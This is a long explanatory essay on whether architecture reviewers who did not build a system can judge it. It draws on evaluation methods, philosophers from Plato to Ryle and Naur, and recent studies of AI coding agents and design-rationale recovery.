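# Can a reviewer who did not build a system judge its architecture?

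## What does reviewing an architecture involve, and in what senses can a reviewer be an outsider?

Software architecture is the set of decisions about a system's parts, connections and technologies that are hard to change later, such as whether an online shop keeps its stock records in one database or several. In an architecture review, or architecture evaluation, reviewers examine these decisions and judge whether the resulting system will serve its purpose. The reviewers may have written the system themselves, but organisations often bring in people who did not, and a regulator or buyer may have to judge a system without ever having written software. How well such people can judge, and what experience of building adds to their judgement, are old questions about expertise that now also apply to people asked to approve architectures that AI systems can draft.

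### Architecture, quality attributes and frameworks

Engineers have never agreed on one definition of architecture. ISO's standard *Software, systems and enterprise — Architecture description* (2022) defines it as the fundamental concepts or properties of a thing in its environment, together with the principles that govern how people realise it and how it evolves. Fowler, in *Software Architecture Guide*, reports the computer scientist Ralph Johnson's objection that no objective test picks out which properties are fundamental. Johnson preferred to define architecture as the understanding of the design that a project's expert developers share. Brodwall (2003), in *Fowler on Architecture*, excerpts an earlier column on the same exchange, which adds that people want to get certain decisions right early because they think those decisions will be hard to change.

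The choice of definition matters to an outsider, who can study a structure on paper but can learn what is in the developers' heads only by getting them to explain it. There is also no fixed list of what counts as architectural. *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, the IEEE's guide to software engineering knowledge, gives the example of a sorting algorithm. In many systems the architect can leave the choice of algorithm to the programmers, but in some the whole system is impossible without a suitable one, so the choice is part of the architecture.

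A quality attribute is a property of a whole system, such as performance, security, ease of change or availability (the share of time the system works). InformIT's *Understanding Quality Attributes in Software Architecture*, a textbook chapter, adds that the property must be measurable or testable and must indicate how well the system meets its stakeholders' needs. The chapter notes that organisations often replace systems with functionally identical ones because the old ones were slow, hard to maintain or open to hackers. arc42's *SEI Quality Model* quotes a later edition of the textbook, which separates attributes of the running system, such as availability, from attributes of its development, such as ease of change. Users can tell directly that a system is slow, but not how hard it is to modify.

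The names of these attributes are too vague to judge an architecture by. Kazman and Pree (2000) give the example of a program whose background colour is easy to change but whose file format is hard to change.

Quality attributes can also conflict. A trade-off is a decision that improves one attribute but worsens another, and Kazman, Klein and colleagues (1998) observe in *The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method* that designers make such decisions constantly but in an ad hoc way. Bass, Clements and Kazman, in *Evaluating an Architecture*, use the example of a heartbeat, a short signal that a machine sends at intervals to show that it is still working. If an online shop's servers each send one a minute, a dead server can go unnoticed for about a minute while orders fail. Sending one a second improves availability because the shop notices the failure almost at once, but it may reduce performance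 because the servers send sixty times as many messages, which use up processing time and network capacity.

Some of the most binding decisions concern frameworks. A framework is ready-made software that supplies a program's overall structure and calls the developer's own code, whereas with a library the developer's code does the calling. Johnson and Foote (1988), in *Designing Reusable Classes*, call the framework's arrangement "inversion of control". One of their examples is MacApp, a framework for Macintosh programs. It supplied the menus, the undo command and the printing, so the programmer mostly wrote code for the program's own kind of document and for drawing it on the screen. This saves a lot of work, but the developer's code has to fit the framework's conventions, so a team that later wants a different framework may have to rewrite much of its program. Johnson and Foote also say that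 for one common type of framework, learning to use it is the same as learning how it is constructed. A reviewer who has never worked with such a framework may not see its drawbacks in a diagram.

### Architecture review, testing and code review

Testers run a program and compare what it does with what it should do. According to the Software Engineering Institute's *Software Qualities* (1998), software would need no architecture if the right answer were the only criterion for accepting it. Tests can also measure speed or recovery from a failure, but only once there is something to run. Reviewers can examine an architecture before then. A main reason to care about architecture, according to Bass, Clements and Kazman's *Software Architecture in Practice* (2021), is that engineers can use it to predict a system's quality attributes before they build the system.

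In code review, a colleague reads a proposed change, often line by line, before it joins the shared code. This catches some architectural problems. *Symptoms of Architecture Erosion in Code Reviews* (2022) examined two projects in OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform, for review comments that pointed to decay in the intended structure. Developers merged 361 of the changes that drew such comments and abandoned 111. In most cases the symptom disappeared, though a few survived in merged code. The abandoned changes are weak evidence that reviewers were protecting the architecture, since the main reason for dropping them was that they failed automated tests. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for Architecture Violations* (2023) notes that existing tools cover breaches of the architecture poorly and proposes a final check by reviewers who know about such breaches.

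Even a perfect check of this sort would show only that each change respects the design, not that the design is good. A reviewer looking at a single change seldom questions the design itself, including choices that every line of the program may depend on, such as the database.

Architecture reviewers also judge something less definite than code. ISO distinguishes an architecture, which is intangible, from an architecture description, the documents and diagrams that express it. Reviewers usually start from the description. If there is none, they have to reconstruct the architecture from source code, interfaces and configuration data. *Review the Architecture*, a guideline from a development method called the Rational Unified Process, compares this work to digging with a pickaxe. An outsider may therefore reach a wrong verdict because the description is poor, not because of what they have or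 haven't built.

### Four kinds of judgement

ISO's *Software, systems and enterprise — Architecture evaluation framework* (2019) lists nine aims for an evaluation, among them assessing quality, identifying risks and supporting decisions. It limits the evaluation to a judgement against specified objectives, and someone else usually decides what to do about the architecture afterwards. Within that limit, a reviewer may have to make four different kinds of judgement.

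One task in reviewing an architecture is to find defects. A hospital may run its records on three servers so that they stay available if any one server fails, while all three depend on a single database. A reviewer who traces what happens when the database fails will find the flaw. According to *Review the Architecture*, checklists help because certain failure patterns recur from project to project. The same guideline warns that a suspected problem is very often not real, and that the reviewer suspects it only because they haven't yet spoken to the right person.

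Checking that the design meets its requirements is different, because somebody must first make the requirements precise. Reviewers do this with scenarios, which are concrete events they test a design against, such as a failure, a load peak or a request for a new function. One of the guideline's examples is "The system processes 200 requests per hour." *Towards Software Architecture as an Auditable Practice* (2026) distinguishes two methods. Reviewers can ask questions about the design, which works for any attribute, or they can measure with simulations and prototypes, which gives more specific answers about fewer attributes. Either way, they typically report risks rather than a plain yes or no.

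A reviewer may instead have to compare alternatives. Kazman and colleagues compared three designs for a furnace server, one with a single server, one with two servers, and one with an "intelligent cache" between client and server. They analysed each for performance and availability before turning to security. Reviewers can also compare designs blind. In *From Textual Requirements to Microservice Architectures* (2026), experts scored designs on a five-point scale without knowing which one a team had implemented and which ones an AI had generated. This removes a bias towards the implemented design, but the scores are still opinions and do not show how the systems would have performed.

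The remaining judgement is a prediction of how the design will fare over years of change. *Architecture Reviews* (Booch, 2010) lists attending to "architectural rot" among the purposes of a review. Fowler says that a poor architecture usually makes software harder to understand, so new features take longer and arrive with more defects. He concedes that nobody can measure this objectively, and relies on experienced developers' estimate that care over internal quality proves worth the effort within weeks. Feedback on a particular prediction is slow. By the time a design has proved easy or hard to change, the team and the requirements may have changed too, and the reviewer may never learn the outcome.

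### Four ways of not having built it

Bass and colleagues treat "outside" as a relative term, since an evaluator may come from outside the project, the business unit or the company. How far outside the evaluator is mainly affects independence. Competence depends more on what the reviewer has built, and "did not build it" covers several situations.

An engineer who has built three hospital record systems and now reviews a fourth, written by another company, is an outside reviewer, meaning a reviewer who did not write the system under review, whatever else they have built. The engineer will know the usual ways such a system fails, but not why this particular team chose this particular database. The engineer would be in much the same position after asking a coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises software over many steps, to produce the fourth system.

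A games programmer with twenty years' experience who reviews a bank's payment system has a different gap in experience. The programmer reads code fluently but may never have had to guarantee that a payment goes through exactly once when the network fails halfway. A reviewer who has never built a comparable system is a non-builder with respect to the one under review. Even people who wrote the system may lack relevant experience. If four recent graduates wrote the payment system as their first job, they would know why every part is there but would never have seen how such a system holds up over many years.

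Experience can also be out of date. An engineer who built an airline booking system on a mainframe in the 1980s understands double bookings well. But if the new system consists of microservices, small services that each run separately and communicate over a network, the engineer may underestimate the drawbacks Fowler lists: more distribution, weaker consistency and a need for mature operations. Fowler also describes architects whose knowledge becomes outdated while they are still in the job, because their group has moved away from daily development.

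Finally, some reviewers have never built software. ISO lists end users, acquirers, regulators and taxpayers among a system's stakeholders. A ward nurse on the panel that chooses a hospital's record system cannot calculate whether the database will cope, but may be the only person present who knows that the wireless network fails in the basement, where staff need the drug charts. Bass and colleagues report that when users, maintainers and others propose scenarios in an evaluation, they usually raise important ones that the project's decision-makers had missed. This shows that people who do not build software can supply a good test of a design, but it does not show whether they can tell if the design passes.

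### Three claims about building and judging

The strong claim is that only builders can judge an architecture. This could mean that only a system's author can judge it, or that only someone who has built a comparable system can. A group of reviewers who reliably reached correct verdicts without the experience one version requires would refute that version. Supporting it would require showing that reviewers without that experience fail even when they have good documents, training and enough time. Johnson and Foote come close to the strong claim when they write that an experienced designer can sometimes invent an abstraction from scratch, but only after implementing concrete versions in several other projects. However, their remark is about inventing a design, and it applies to judging one only if judging draws on the same ability.

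The weak claim, that building systems helps a person review architectures, fits much professional opinion. *Review the Architecture* says that reviewers should have the profile of a software architect and that they find problems mostly by judgement based on knowledge and experience. But people who have built many systems have usually also read more designs, sat through more reviews and talked to more engineers, and any of these might have improved their judgement instead. A useful study would compare reviewers who differ only in building experience. An experiment would be better still if it assigned some learners to build a system and others to spend the same time studying one, then had both groups review an unfamiliar design.

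One view is that a reviewer who has method and knowledge gains nothing more from having built systems. Its supporters can cite the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), a structured evaluation led by a team from outside the project. Bass and colleagues state that the evaluators need not be familiar with the architecture beforehand, and *Agents as Architecture Evaluators* (2026) automates the method with AI agents. ATAM counters the claim that only a system's authors can judge its architecture, but it is much weaker evidence that people who have never built systems can, because its evaluators must be recognised as competent and some are experts in particular quality attributes. *Towards Software Architecture as an Auditable Practice* also reports that some practitioners complain that evaluation methods can depend too much on personal experience. The view would be better supported if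 non-builders using such a method did as well as builders using it. A gap that remained after both groups had the same training would count against it.

Results for one kind of judgement may not hold for another. Researchers can test how well reviewers find defects quickly and fairly cleanly, by planting defects in a design and counting how many each reviewer finds. To test predictions about years of change, they need a record of what reviewers forecast and what later happened to the system. Agreement with a panel of experienced architects would be a poor substitute, because it assumes the panel is right.

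## Must someone be able to make a thing in order to judge it?

Philosophers have disagreed about this since Plato, partly because they reasoned from different examples. Some thought of houses and meals and concluded that users judge best, while others concluded from music or chess that a judge must be able to play. A software architecture is like a house in some respects and a chess game in others, so each argument applies to only some of a reviewer's judgements.

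### Users as judges

In *Republic*, Plato says that three arts concern every object: using it, making it and imitating it. A painter can paint a horse's bit without knowing what makes a bit good, and according to Plato even the smith who makes the bit does not know this. Only the rider does, because the excellence of an implement depends solely on its use. Similarly, a flute-player knows which flutes play well and tells the flute-maker what to make. The maker has to trust the player, and so has correct belief about flutes but not knowledge.

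Aristotle writes in *Politics* that in some arts the artist is neither the only judge of the product nor the best one. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook. He limits this to arts whose products people can recognise without having the skill to make them.

Users can judge some qualities of software better than its developers can. A ward nurse, for example, knows from ordinary use whether a hospital's record system takes too long to open a drug chart, whether the screen shows allergies where staff will look, and how often the system stops working in the middle of a shift.

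Other qualities do not show up in ordinary use. Nobody on the ward can tell whether the hospital could restore its records from a backup until it has to. A thief may copy every record without changing anything the staff see on their screens. A system that is quick for 200 staff may be unusable when the hospital merges with another and 2,000 people log in. Users do notice when new functions take years to arrive, but they cannot tell whether the cause is a poor structure, a small team or a slow approval process. So even if Plato's premise is true, it does not support his conclusion in these cases. A backup is good only because of its use, but the people who rely on it may never have used it. In a note to the passage, the translator Paul Shorey also quotes the poet Coleridge's contrary view that a groom generally knows more about horses than his master does.

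Another difficulty is that architecture reviewers often work before there is a system to use, whereas the flute-player has a flute to try. Users can still set the standard from their experience of earlier systems, much as the flute-player tells the maker what kind of flute to make, but they cannot tell from that experience whether the design will meet the standard.

It also matters who counts as a user. Plato's rider and Aristotle's pilot are both skilled. For ease of change, the users of an architecture are the programmers who modify the system. A programmer who has spent five years changing a payment system that other people designed may well judge its structure better than the designers, who moved on after the first release. This counts against the claim that only a system's author can judge it, but it doesn't support the idea that reviewers who have never programmed can.

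Reviewers who have neither used nor built anything similar are closest to the audience in Plato's discussion of imitation. Plato says a poet who knows nothing about cobbling can talk about it so well that equally ignorant listeners, who judge only by the words, think the account excellent. An architecture description full of the right vocabulary could impress a reviewer in the same way. Discussing optical illusions, Plato says that measuring, counting and weighing protect people from being misled by appearances. A reviewer can learn to measure without having built anything, although someone still has to know what to measure.

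### Judges who have studied the art

Aristotle considers the objection that only physicians should call physicians to account. He replies that there are three kinds of physician: the ordinary practitioner, the physician of a higher class, and "the intelligent man who has studied the art". He says people credit this educated person with the power of judging as much as they do the professors of the art. This is an early version of the view that a reviewer who knows enough does not need to build. However, Aristotle is reporting whom people accept as judges, and he offers no evidence that the educated person's verdicts are as good as the professors'.

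Aristotle also argues that a group can judge better than an expert. He says the many judge music and poetry better than a single man because some understand one part and some another. He admits it is unclear whether this holds for every group. It should hold for a review panel only if the members know different things. A nurse, a network engineer and an accountant may together understand most of a record system, but a panel of ten nurses would know no more about its database than one nurse would.

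Elsewhere, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes that experienced people judge the works in their field correctly and understand how the maker achieved them. The inexperienced must be content if they can see whether the work is well or badly made. He applies this to laws. Someone without practice who reads through a collection of laws will not judge correctly which ones suit which circumstances, except by a gift of nature, just as nobody seems to become a doctor by studying textbooks. Software engineers have similar collections in books that catalogue common designs. If the comparison holds, a non-builder could read all of them and still not know which design suits a small bank.

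On music, Aristotle says it is difficult, if not impossible, for people who do not perform to be good judges of performance. He has just mentioned an apparent counterexample, the Spartans, who judge music accurately without ever having learnt it. He recommends that children learn to play, though not to the level of professional contests, and says they may give up performing when they are older. On this view a judge needs some practice, but it can be modest and long past. That is more plausible for music than for software, where experience goes out of date sooner.

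These remarks are easier to reconcile if the need for practice depends on how the merits of the product become apparent. A guest can taste whether the food is good. Whether a law suits a city depends on the circumstances and may take years to become clear, so judging it requires prediction. A reviewer judging the speed of a running system is like the guest, but one judging whether a design will still be easy to change in ten years is more like the judge of laws. Aristotle thinks study without practice is not enough for judging laws.

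### Ryle on critics

The Oxford philosopher Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, gives the best-known argument that a judge must share the maker's skill. He was not writing about quality control. As *What you know when you know how someone behaves* points out, the relevant section attacks theories of how people interpret other minds. Critics come into it as examples. The argument runs roughly as follows:

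1. Two people watch a game of chess, and one of them cannot play. Both see the same moves, but only the one who can play appreciates which are clever and which are stupid.
2. The difference is not that this spectator infers hidden events in the players' minds. Nobody can observe such events in another person, so nobody could establish which moves go with which events.
3. The player who makes a move and the spectator who judges it apply the same rules and criteria.
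4. Making and judging are therefore different exercises of the same know-how.
5. So anyone who understands a performance must have "some degree of competence in performances of that kind".

Ryle concludes that a competent critic of prose, experiments or embroidery "must at least know how to write, experiment or sew". But he says a judge need not be able to put criticisms into words. A young sailor can see that someone is tying a knot clumsily without being able to describe how to tie it. Ryle also allows that a judge can be much less competent than the performer, as when a good drama critic is an indifferent playwright. Lower competence does limit the judge's understanding, though. An ordinary chess-player can partly follow a champion's tactics, but is never as quick or as sure in interpreting the moves as the champion is in making them.

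How much this demands of an architecture reviewer depends on what counts as competence. If competence means being able to produce a passable design, step 3 does not show that a reviewer needs it. If designer and reviewer apply the same criteria, the reviewer has to understand those criteria and be able to apply them. But someone can understand the requirement that no single failure may stop the record system, and trace a diagram to check whether the system meets it, without being able to design one that does.

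Competence could instead mean something broader. Ryle himself says that people use their knowledge of how to tie a clove-hitch when they tie one, correct a pupil, trace a faulty knot to the error that produced it, or predict what a slip will lead to. On this reading, a reviewer who reliably finds faults in designs already has some of the designer's competence, whether or not they have built a system. Ryle's conclusion then still holds, but an organisation can no longer use it to decide whether to choose reviewers who have built systems.

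Ryle also doesn't say how similar the performances must be. His examples of writing, experimenting and sewing are broad. The games programmer who reviews a bank's payment system would qualify under a standard that broad, because both jobs are programming. But Ryle also says that seeing a joke requires the special brand of humour to which the joke belongs. The games programmer may not qualify under that narrower standard, having never built anything that handles payments. The argument alone gives no reason to prefer either standard.

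Judging a product also differs from judging a performance. Chess spectators judge how well someone is playing, whereas an architecture reviewer mainly has to judge whether the system will serve its purpose, which does not depend only on the designer's skill. A skilful architect may produce a bad design because the client gave the wrong figures for demand, and a clumsy one may copy a good design without understanding it. In either case, the reviewer could find out whether the design works by testing a prototype under the real load. Ryle's argument applies better when the reviewer has to work out what the designer was trying to do, such as when deciding whether an odd arrangement is a mistake or a deliberate trade-off.

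Finally, Ryle writes about a critic's abilities rather than the critic's past work. He thinks people acquire skills through training, not simply by being given information, but he does not show that the training must consist of building complete systems. A reviewer might acquire the same competence by diagnosing failures or by designing systems on paper and hearing what is wrong with them. The computer scientist Peter Naur later used Ryle's ideas to describe what programmers understand about their own programs, which is narrower than competence at a kind of work.

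Competence also makes certain errors possible. Ryle observes that only someone who knows a game can misread a move as part of a familiar manoeuvre, and that two different knots may begin with the same ten motions. An engineer who has built three record systems may see that a fourth begins like a familiar design and assume the rest is the same. A reviewer without that experience would not make this mistake, but might also miss things the engineer would notice.

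### What comes from having made something

A separate tradition holds that people know best what they themselves have made. Giambattista Vico, a professor of rhetoric in Naples, gave its most famous statement in 1710, when he wrote that "the true is precisely what is made". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico* explains that he thought knowing a thing meant knowing the causes that produced it. Esposito's *Vico and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition* traces the idea from Hippocrates and his disciples to the physicist Richard Feynman, who had a saying on his blackboard that people cannot understand what they cannot build.

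Few software developers meet the standard that Vico's principle sets. Daboin's *Vico on the Meaning and Nature of Scientific Cognition* reports Vico's view that only God understands things completely, because God made all their elements and contains them. A software team makes a few of its system's elements, but it takes the database, the framework and the operating system from other people and knows them only as a user does. If forty programmers wrote the rest, each made a small part, so by Vico's standard each is an outsider to most of the system.

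Floridi (2016), in *What a maker's knowledge could be*, asks what exactly a maker knows that others do not. In his example, Alice moves a white pawn two squares, Bob watches her, and Bob tells Carol, who did not see it. All three hold the same information, since none of them would learn anything if someone announced the move to them. But they can account for it in different ways. Bob can say that he saw the pawn move, while Carol has only Bob's message. Alice can say that she moved it herself, as part of a particular opening, and she would know this even if she were playing by correspondence and could not see the board. Likewise, if she has put two spoons of sugar in Bob's coffee, she knows that it is sweet without tasting it. Floridi says that Bob cannot have this kind of access to the fact, since he did not make it true.

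Floridi assumes that Alice succeeds in what she is trying to do. This is reasonable for simple actions, though she might have picked up the salt by mistake. In architecture, whether the designer has succeeded is the question under review. A designer who puts a hospital's records on three servers knows that there are three, and why. The designer does not know in the same way that the records will stay available, because all three servers may share a database whose failure would make the records unavailable. So maker's knowledge, as Floridi defines it, covers the decisions and the reasons for them much better than the resulting quality attributes. To learn about those, the designer has to test and calculate like anyone else.

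A reviewer can learn most of what the author knows. The reviewer can read that there are three servers, and the author can explain why. The reviewer did not make that choice, but doesn't need to have made it to judge whether it was right. In practice, having made the choice matters when nobody wrote the reasons down, because the author may be the only source of them.

A more general kind of maker's knowledge also exists, which does not require having made the particular object. Floridi (2011), in *A defence of constructionism*, argues that people know something when they can build it, and he counts modelling, simulating and reproducing as building. He thinks this approach should complement, or even replace, Plato's emphasis on the user. Vico had similarly said that in physics, people take a claim about nature to be true when they can make something similar in an experiment. An outside reviewer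 can do the same on a small scale by prototyping the part of the design that looks doubtful. The reviewer may never have built a comparable system, but is no longer judging this one only from a description.

### Whether knowing how is knowing facts

Ryle's remarks about critics belong to a larger theory of know-how. In *Knowing How*, Cath (2019) divides the view philosophers took from Ryle into two claims, first that knowing how to do something is not a kind of knowledge of facts, and second that it is some kind of ability. If the first claim is false, documents and textbooks might in principle give a non-builder everything a builder knows.

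Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge. On their account, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for oneself to swim. The difficulty is that a non-swimmer can watch someone swim, be told by an instructor that they could swim that way too, and believe it, yet still not know how to swim. Their reply, as Rusu (2025) explains in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, is that the swimmer knows the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly a way of thinking of it that is suited to swimming. Rusu adds that this notion remains controversial and that critics have found it poorly motivated or underdeveloped.

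This dispute has only a limited bearing on architecture reviewers. If Stanley and Williamson are right, a non-builder could still lack the practical way of thinking, and perhaps only practice provides it. But a reviewer may not need it, because judging whether an arrangement of servers is a way to keep records available is different from being ready to set it up. The same issue arises with their example of a ski instructor who is said to know how to perform a stunt but cannot perform it. Philosophers disagree about whether the instructor really knows how, but an instructor who can reliably spot what skiers do wrong is a good judge either way.

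### Questions for experiment

None of these arguments establishes how much building experience a reviewer needs, and several depend on facts about how people learn. The more demanding reading of Ryle would be refuted if researchers found people who could not produce a passable design but could reliably spot the serious flaws in other people's. A study looking for such people would have to test design ability directly, because years of employment are a poor measure of it.

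A study could test how similar a reviewer's earlier work must be by asking engineers who have built payment systems, games programmers, and people who have only studied designs to review the same payment system. If the games programmers did no better than the people who had only studied designs, general programming experience would be of little help in that kind of review. Aristotle's advice about music suggests also comparing reviewers who built a few small systems long ago with reviewers who still build systems. Researchers would also need to separate the effect of building systems from the effect of talking to builders, since some sociologists hold that long conversation with practitioners can teach a person to judge as they do.

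## What does the author of a program know that a reader of it does not?

People who have written a program can usually say why it is structured as it is and where a new function would fit. An outside reviewer starts with the code and whatever documents the authors left. Naur (1985) argues in *Programming as Theory Building* that these can never give a reader everything the authors know.

### Naur's notion of a theory

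Naur thinks programmers' main product is their own knowledge of how the program handles some activity in the world. He considers the code and documents secondary, contrary to the common view that programming is the production of program text. He calls this knowledge a theory, a word he takes from Ryle. Someone who has a theory in Ryle's sense can do certain things well and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them. Having a theory also requires seeing where its general principles apply. A person who has Newton's theory of mechanics knows that force equals mass times acceleration, sees how this law applies to a pendulum and to the planets, and can recognise other cases that it covers.

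According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond the documents. First, the programmer can explain how the program relates to the world. In a bank's payment system, for example, the programmer can point to the code that deals with refunds and say what any other piece of code is for. Second, the programmer can justify each part, such as why the system records a payment before it contacts the other bank. Naur accepts that such justifications may use design rules and calculations, but says that programmers use intuition to judge which rules apply. Third, the programmer can respond well when someone wants the program changed. If the bank decides to offer payment in instalments, the programmer may see that these resemble the standing orders the system already handles, and build on that.

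Naur's argument that documents cannot hold the whole theory depends mainly on this ability to make changes:

1. People keep changing the programs they use, because their needs change.
2. Programmers can usually make a change in several ways that all work. Some fit the existing design, while others are patches that make the program harder to change next time.
3. To find a way that fits, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles what the program already does.
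4. Nobody can state criteria for such resemblances, just as nobody can for faces, tunes or the taste of wine.
5. So no set of written rules enables a reader to do what someone with the theory can do.

The argument is weakest where it moves from rules to documents in general. People learn to recognise a face from photographs, although nobody can write down the criteria they use. Similarly, a reader might learn to judge a new change to the payment system from a document that describes ten past changes and explains why each fitted the design. Naur himself says that the quality of a programmer's theory depends largely on familiarity with model solutions to typical problems.

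Naur also claims that simplicity and good structure make sense only in terms of the theory, because they compare the program with others that would have done the same job, and those exist only as possibilities in the programmer's understanding. If he were right, an outside reviewer could not judge whether a design is simple. But reviewers can think of alternatives too. An engineer who has built several payment systems may think of more alternatives than four recent graduates who wrote one as their first job. However, the engineer does not know which alternatives the team's circumstances ruled out.

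### The compiler and the monitoring system

Naur supports his view with two cases known to him from his own experience or from people directly involved. In one, group A had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run, and it worked very well. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly extended version of the language, on a different computer, and decided to start from A's. B received the annotated code and extensive written discussion of the design, and its contract also entitled it to personal advice from A.

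A found that several of B's major proposals for adding the extensions didn't use facilities the compiler already had, and relied on patches that would have destroyed its power and simplicity. A's members saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. With their help, B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in B's organisation later took it over without A's guidance. After about ten years, a member of A learned that the original structure was still visible but that all kinds of additions had made it ineffective.

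Naur takes this as evidence that even full documentation does not convey the deeper insight into a design. It is also a case of people successfully reviewing proposals they had not written. A was a better judge of B's proposals than B was because A knew the system that the extensions had to fit. The case therefore supports choosing reviewers who know the existing system, but it does not support the claim that only the author of a change can judge it.

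But group A had written the original compiler, so the case cannot show whether its insight came from writing the system or from long experience with it. Naur's other case helps a little. A program of about 200,000 lines monitored industrial production, and its producer adapted it to each customer's sensors and displays. The producer's installation and fault-finding programmers had worked on the system full time for several years, starting while it was still being designed. They diagnosed faults almost entirely from what they knew and from the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would be useful to them. Programmers who looked after individual installations had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but they regularly ran into difficulties because they had misunderstood the documents. The producer's fault-finders resolved these difficulties easily.

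Naur does not say that the fault-finders had written the system. If they had mainly installed and repaired other people's code, someone can gain the understanding he describes by working with a system for a long time, without having written it. The fault-finders had probably also seen many more faults than the staff of any one installation.

Neither case is strong evidence. Naur does not identify the groups or count how often readers misunderstood the documents, and A judged both B's proposals and what later happened to the compiler. He also reports that A's documents discussed at length the facilities that B overlooked. *Holding A Theory*, a critical essay on Naur, infers that B had the information but did not know which parts of it mattered. If so, a short guide to extending the compiler might have prevented some of the mistakes. A could evidently put the relevant knowledge into words once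 it had a concrete proposal to respond to. An architecture reviewer may therefore learn more by asking the authors how they would make a particular change than by asking them to explain the design in general.

### Whether documents can restore a theory

In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if computers go on running it. He writes that rebuilding the theory from the documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He also makes the weaker claim that revival is at best costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original and does not quite match the code. Under the weaker claim, a new team could still build a theory good enough to work with, which is what most owners of old software need. Naur prefers to discard the code and let the new team solve the problem afresh. He says this would cost no more than revival, but gives no figures.

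The computer scientist Donald Knuth agreed with most of the essay but not with this part. He believed that better documentation methods could communicate everything people need to maintain and modify a program. Miller's *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs* quotes this objection and answers it with Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. A person could know every fact about juggling and still be unable to juggle. Similarly, to have the theory of a program is to be prepared to change it, explain it and answer questions about it. No text is a state of being prepared, so no document can contain the theory.

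This does not refute Knuth, because a document need not contain an ability to help a reader acquire it. Knuth could accept that maintainers also need practice and still hold that good documents can tell them all they need to be told. The comparison with juggling is also misleading, because juggling requires trained movements at full speed, whereas a programmer can work slowly, look things up and test each change. *Programming as Theory Building*, a commentary that shares its title with Naur's essay, is more moderate. It says that someone who has the theory can save a newcomer a lot of time by answering questions, but that newcomers must still work to build their own version of it. That leaves open how much a newcomer could achieve through long work with the code when nobody is left to ask.

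*A Philosophical Re-Appraisal of Peter Naur's Notion of "programming as Theory Building"* (Wyssusek, 2007) explains why two teams are unlikely to rebuild the same theory of a program. Programmers' knowledge includes technical skill and practical wisdom as well as general truths, and each team interprets the program using what it already knows. If this is right, how much a reader can recover depends on the reader's background. An engineer who has built payment systems should get more out of a payment system's documents than a games programmer would. This is a reason to value experience of comparable systems, though the argument is philosophical and includes no measurements.

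Some recent writers go further than Knuth. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) holds that well-written natural language is a highly effective way to convey a program's theory. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) takes the opposite view to Naur, arguing that coding agents remember nothing between sessions, so the theory must exist outside them, mainly in the code, where people can inspect, run and verify it. That is plausible for what a program does. A reviewer can learn from the code what happens to a payment when the network fails, but not which designs the team rejected, unless somebody recorded them in a comment.

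### What records preserve of the reasons

The reasons for a decision are facts, so Naur's argument allows for writing them down, but people do so unevenly. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, traced the reasons for 63 changes in five popular open-source Java projects. The messages attached to the changes mostly gave the goal. The need for a change and any alternatives to it appeared more often in problem reports and discussions of proposed changes, though alternatives appeared less often overall. For example, in the message for one change to OkHttp, a networking library, the developers wrote only that they were dropping support for a protocol feature. The reason, a bug in Android that could crash programs, was in a code comment and two problem reports, one of which also listed possible workarounds.

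Sun and colleagues also built an AI tool that collects such passages. On 50 of the changes, it found 93% of the sentences that stated a goal, need or alternative, but only about half of the sentences it picked out stated one. Much of what developers wrote down can therefore be recovered, even when it is scattered. However, no tool can collect reasons that nobody recorded, and the sample left out unusually large changes, which are probably more likely to be architectural.

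A model that has only the code changes does worse. Karan, Dhar and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?*, gave four models the code and message for each of 30 changes, asked them to state the design decision behind it, and compared the answers with what the developers had written. One of the researchers checked the best model's answers by hand and found that many described the change but not the reason for it. For a change to the Cassandra database, the model listed new techniques for handling log files without mentioning that they were meant to improve performance. Karan and colleagues attribute this to the input, because the reasons are usually found elsewhere. A stronger model might guess better, but a reviewer would still not know whether the guess was the team's actual reason.

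Documents can also be wrong about the system they describe. Many developers now write instruction files for coding agents, including rules about which parts of a program may depend on which. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 such rules in open-source projects and confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them on the day they were written. Several of these 33 described an architecture that the team was still moving towards, though the wording often didn't show this. An outside reviewer who relied on such a file could approve a structure that does not exist yet. They also cite *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of popular projects in which 74% of the instructions gave no reason.

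### Rebuilding software from recovered documents

In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a program's design survives when an AI reconstructs the design documents from the existing software. They gave a language model a map of each program's parts and their dependencies, and files such as the project's introduction for users. The model used these to write a statement of what the stakeholders wanted, a list of requirements and a description of the architecture. A coding agent then rebuilt 29 small Python libraries without seeing the original code.

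The agent received either the statement of intent alone or all three documents. In both conditions it also received 30% of the tests and a list of the names that the tests relied on. The researchers used the remaining tests to grade the result. They ran each combination three times, with documents from two models, which gave 340 usable runs.

| Measure | Intent only | All three documents |
|---|---|---|
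| Hidden tests passed | 33.7% | 35.8% |
| Match with the original's modules (0 to 1) | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The difference in tests passed was small enough to be chance. The low pass rates also do not show that the documents were useless, because 69% of the runs used all their allowed steps. The improvement in structure was statistically significant. It comes from the 24 libraries where the list of names did not already reveal every module (a separate unit of code). The structure score combines how many of the agent's modules matched the original's and how many of the original's modules the agent recreated.

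Sas and colleagues conclude that the documents convey design that the tests do not capture. However, the score matches modules by name, and the documents supplied many of the names. A second measure, which ignored module names and checked whether the agent grouped functions as the original did, showed no improvement. The researchers reply that documents naming more modules did not lead to larger gains, but with only 24 libraries they could easily have missed such an effect.

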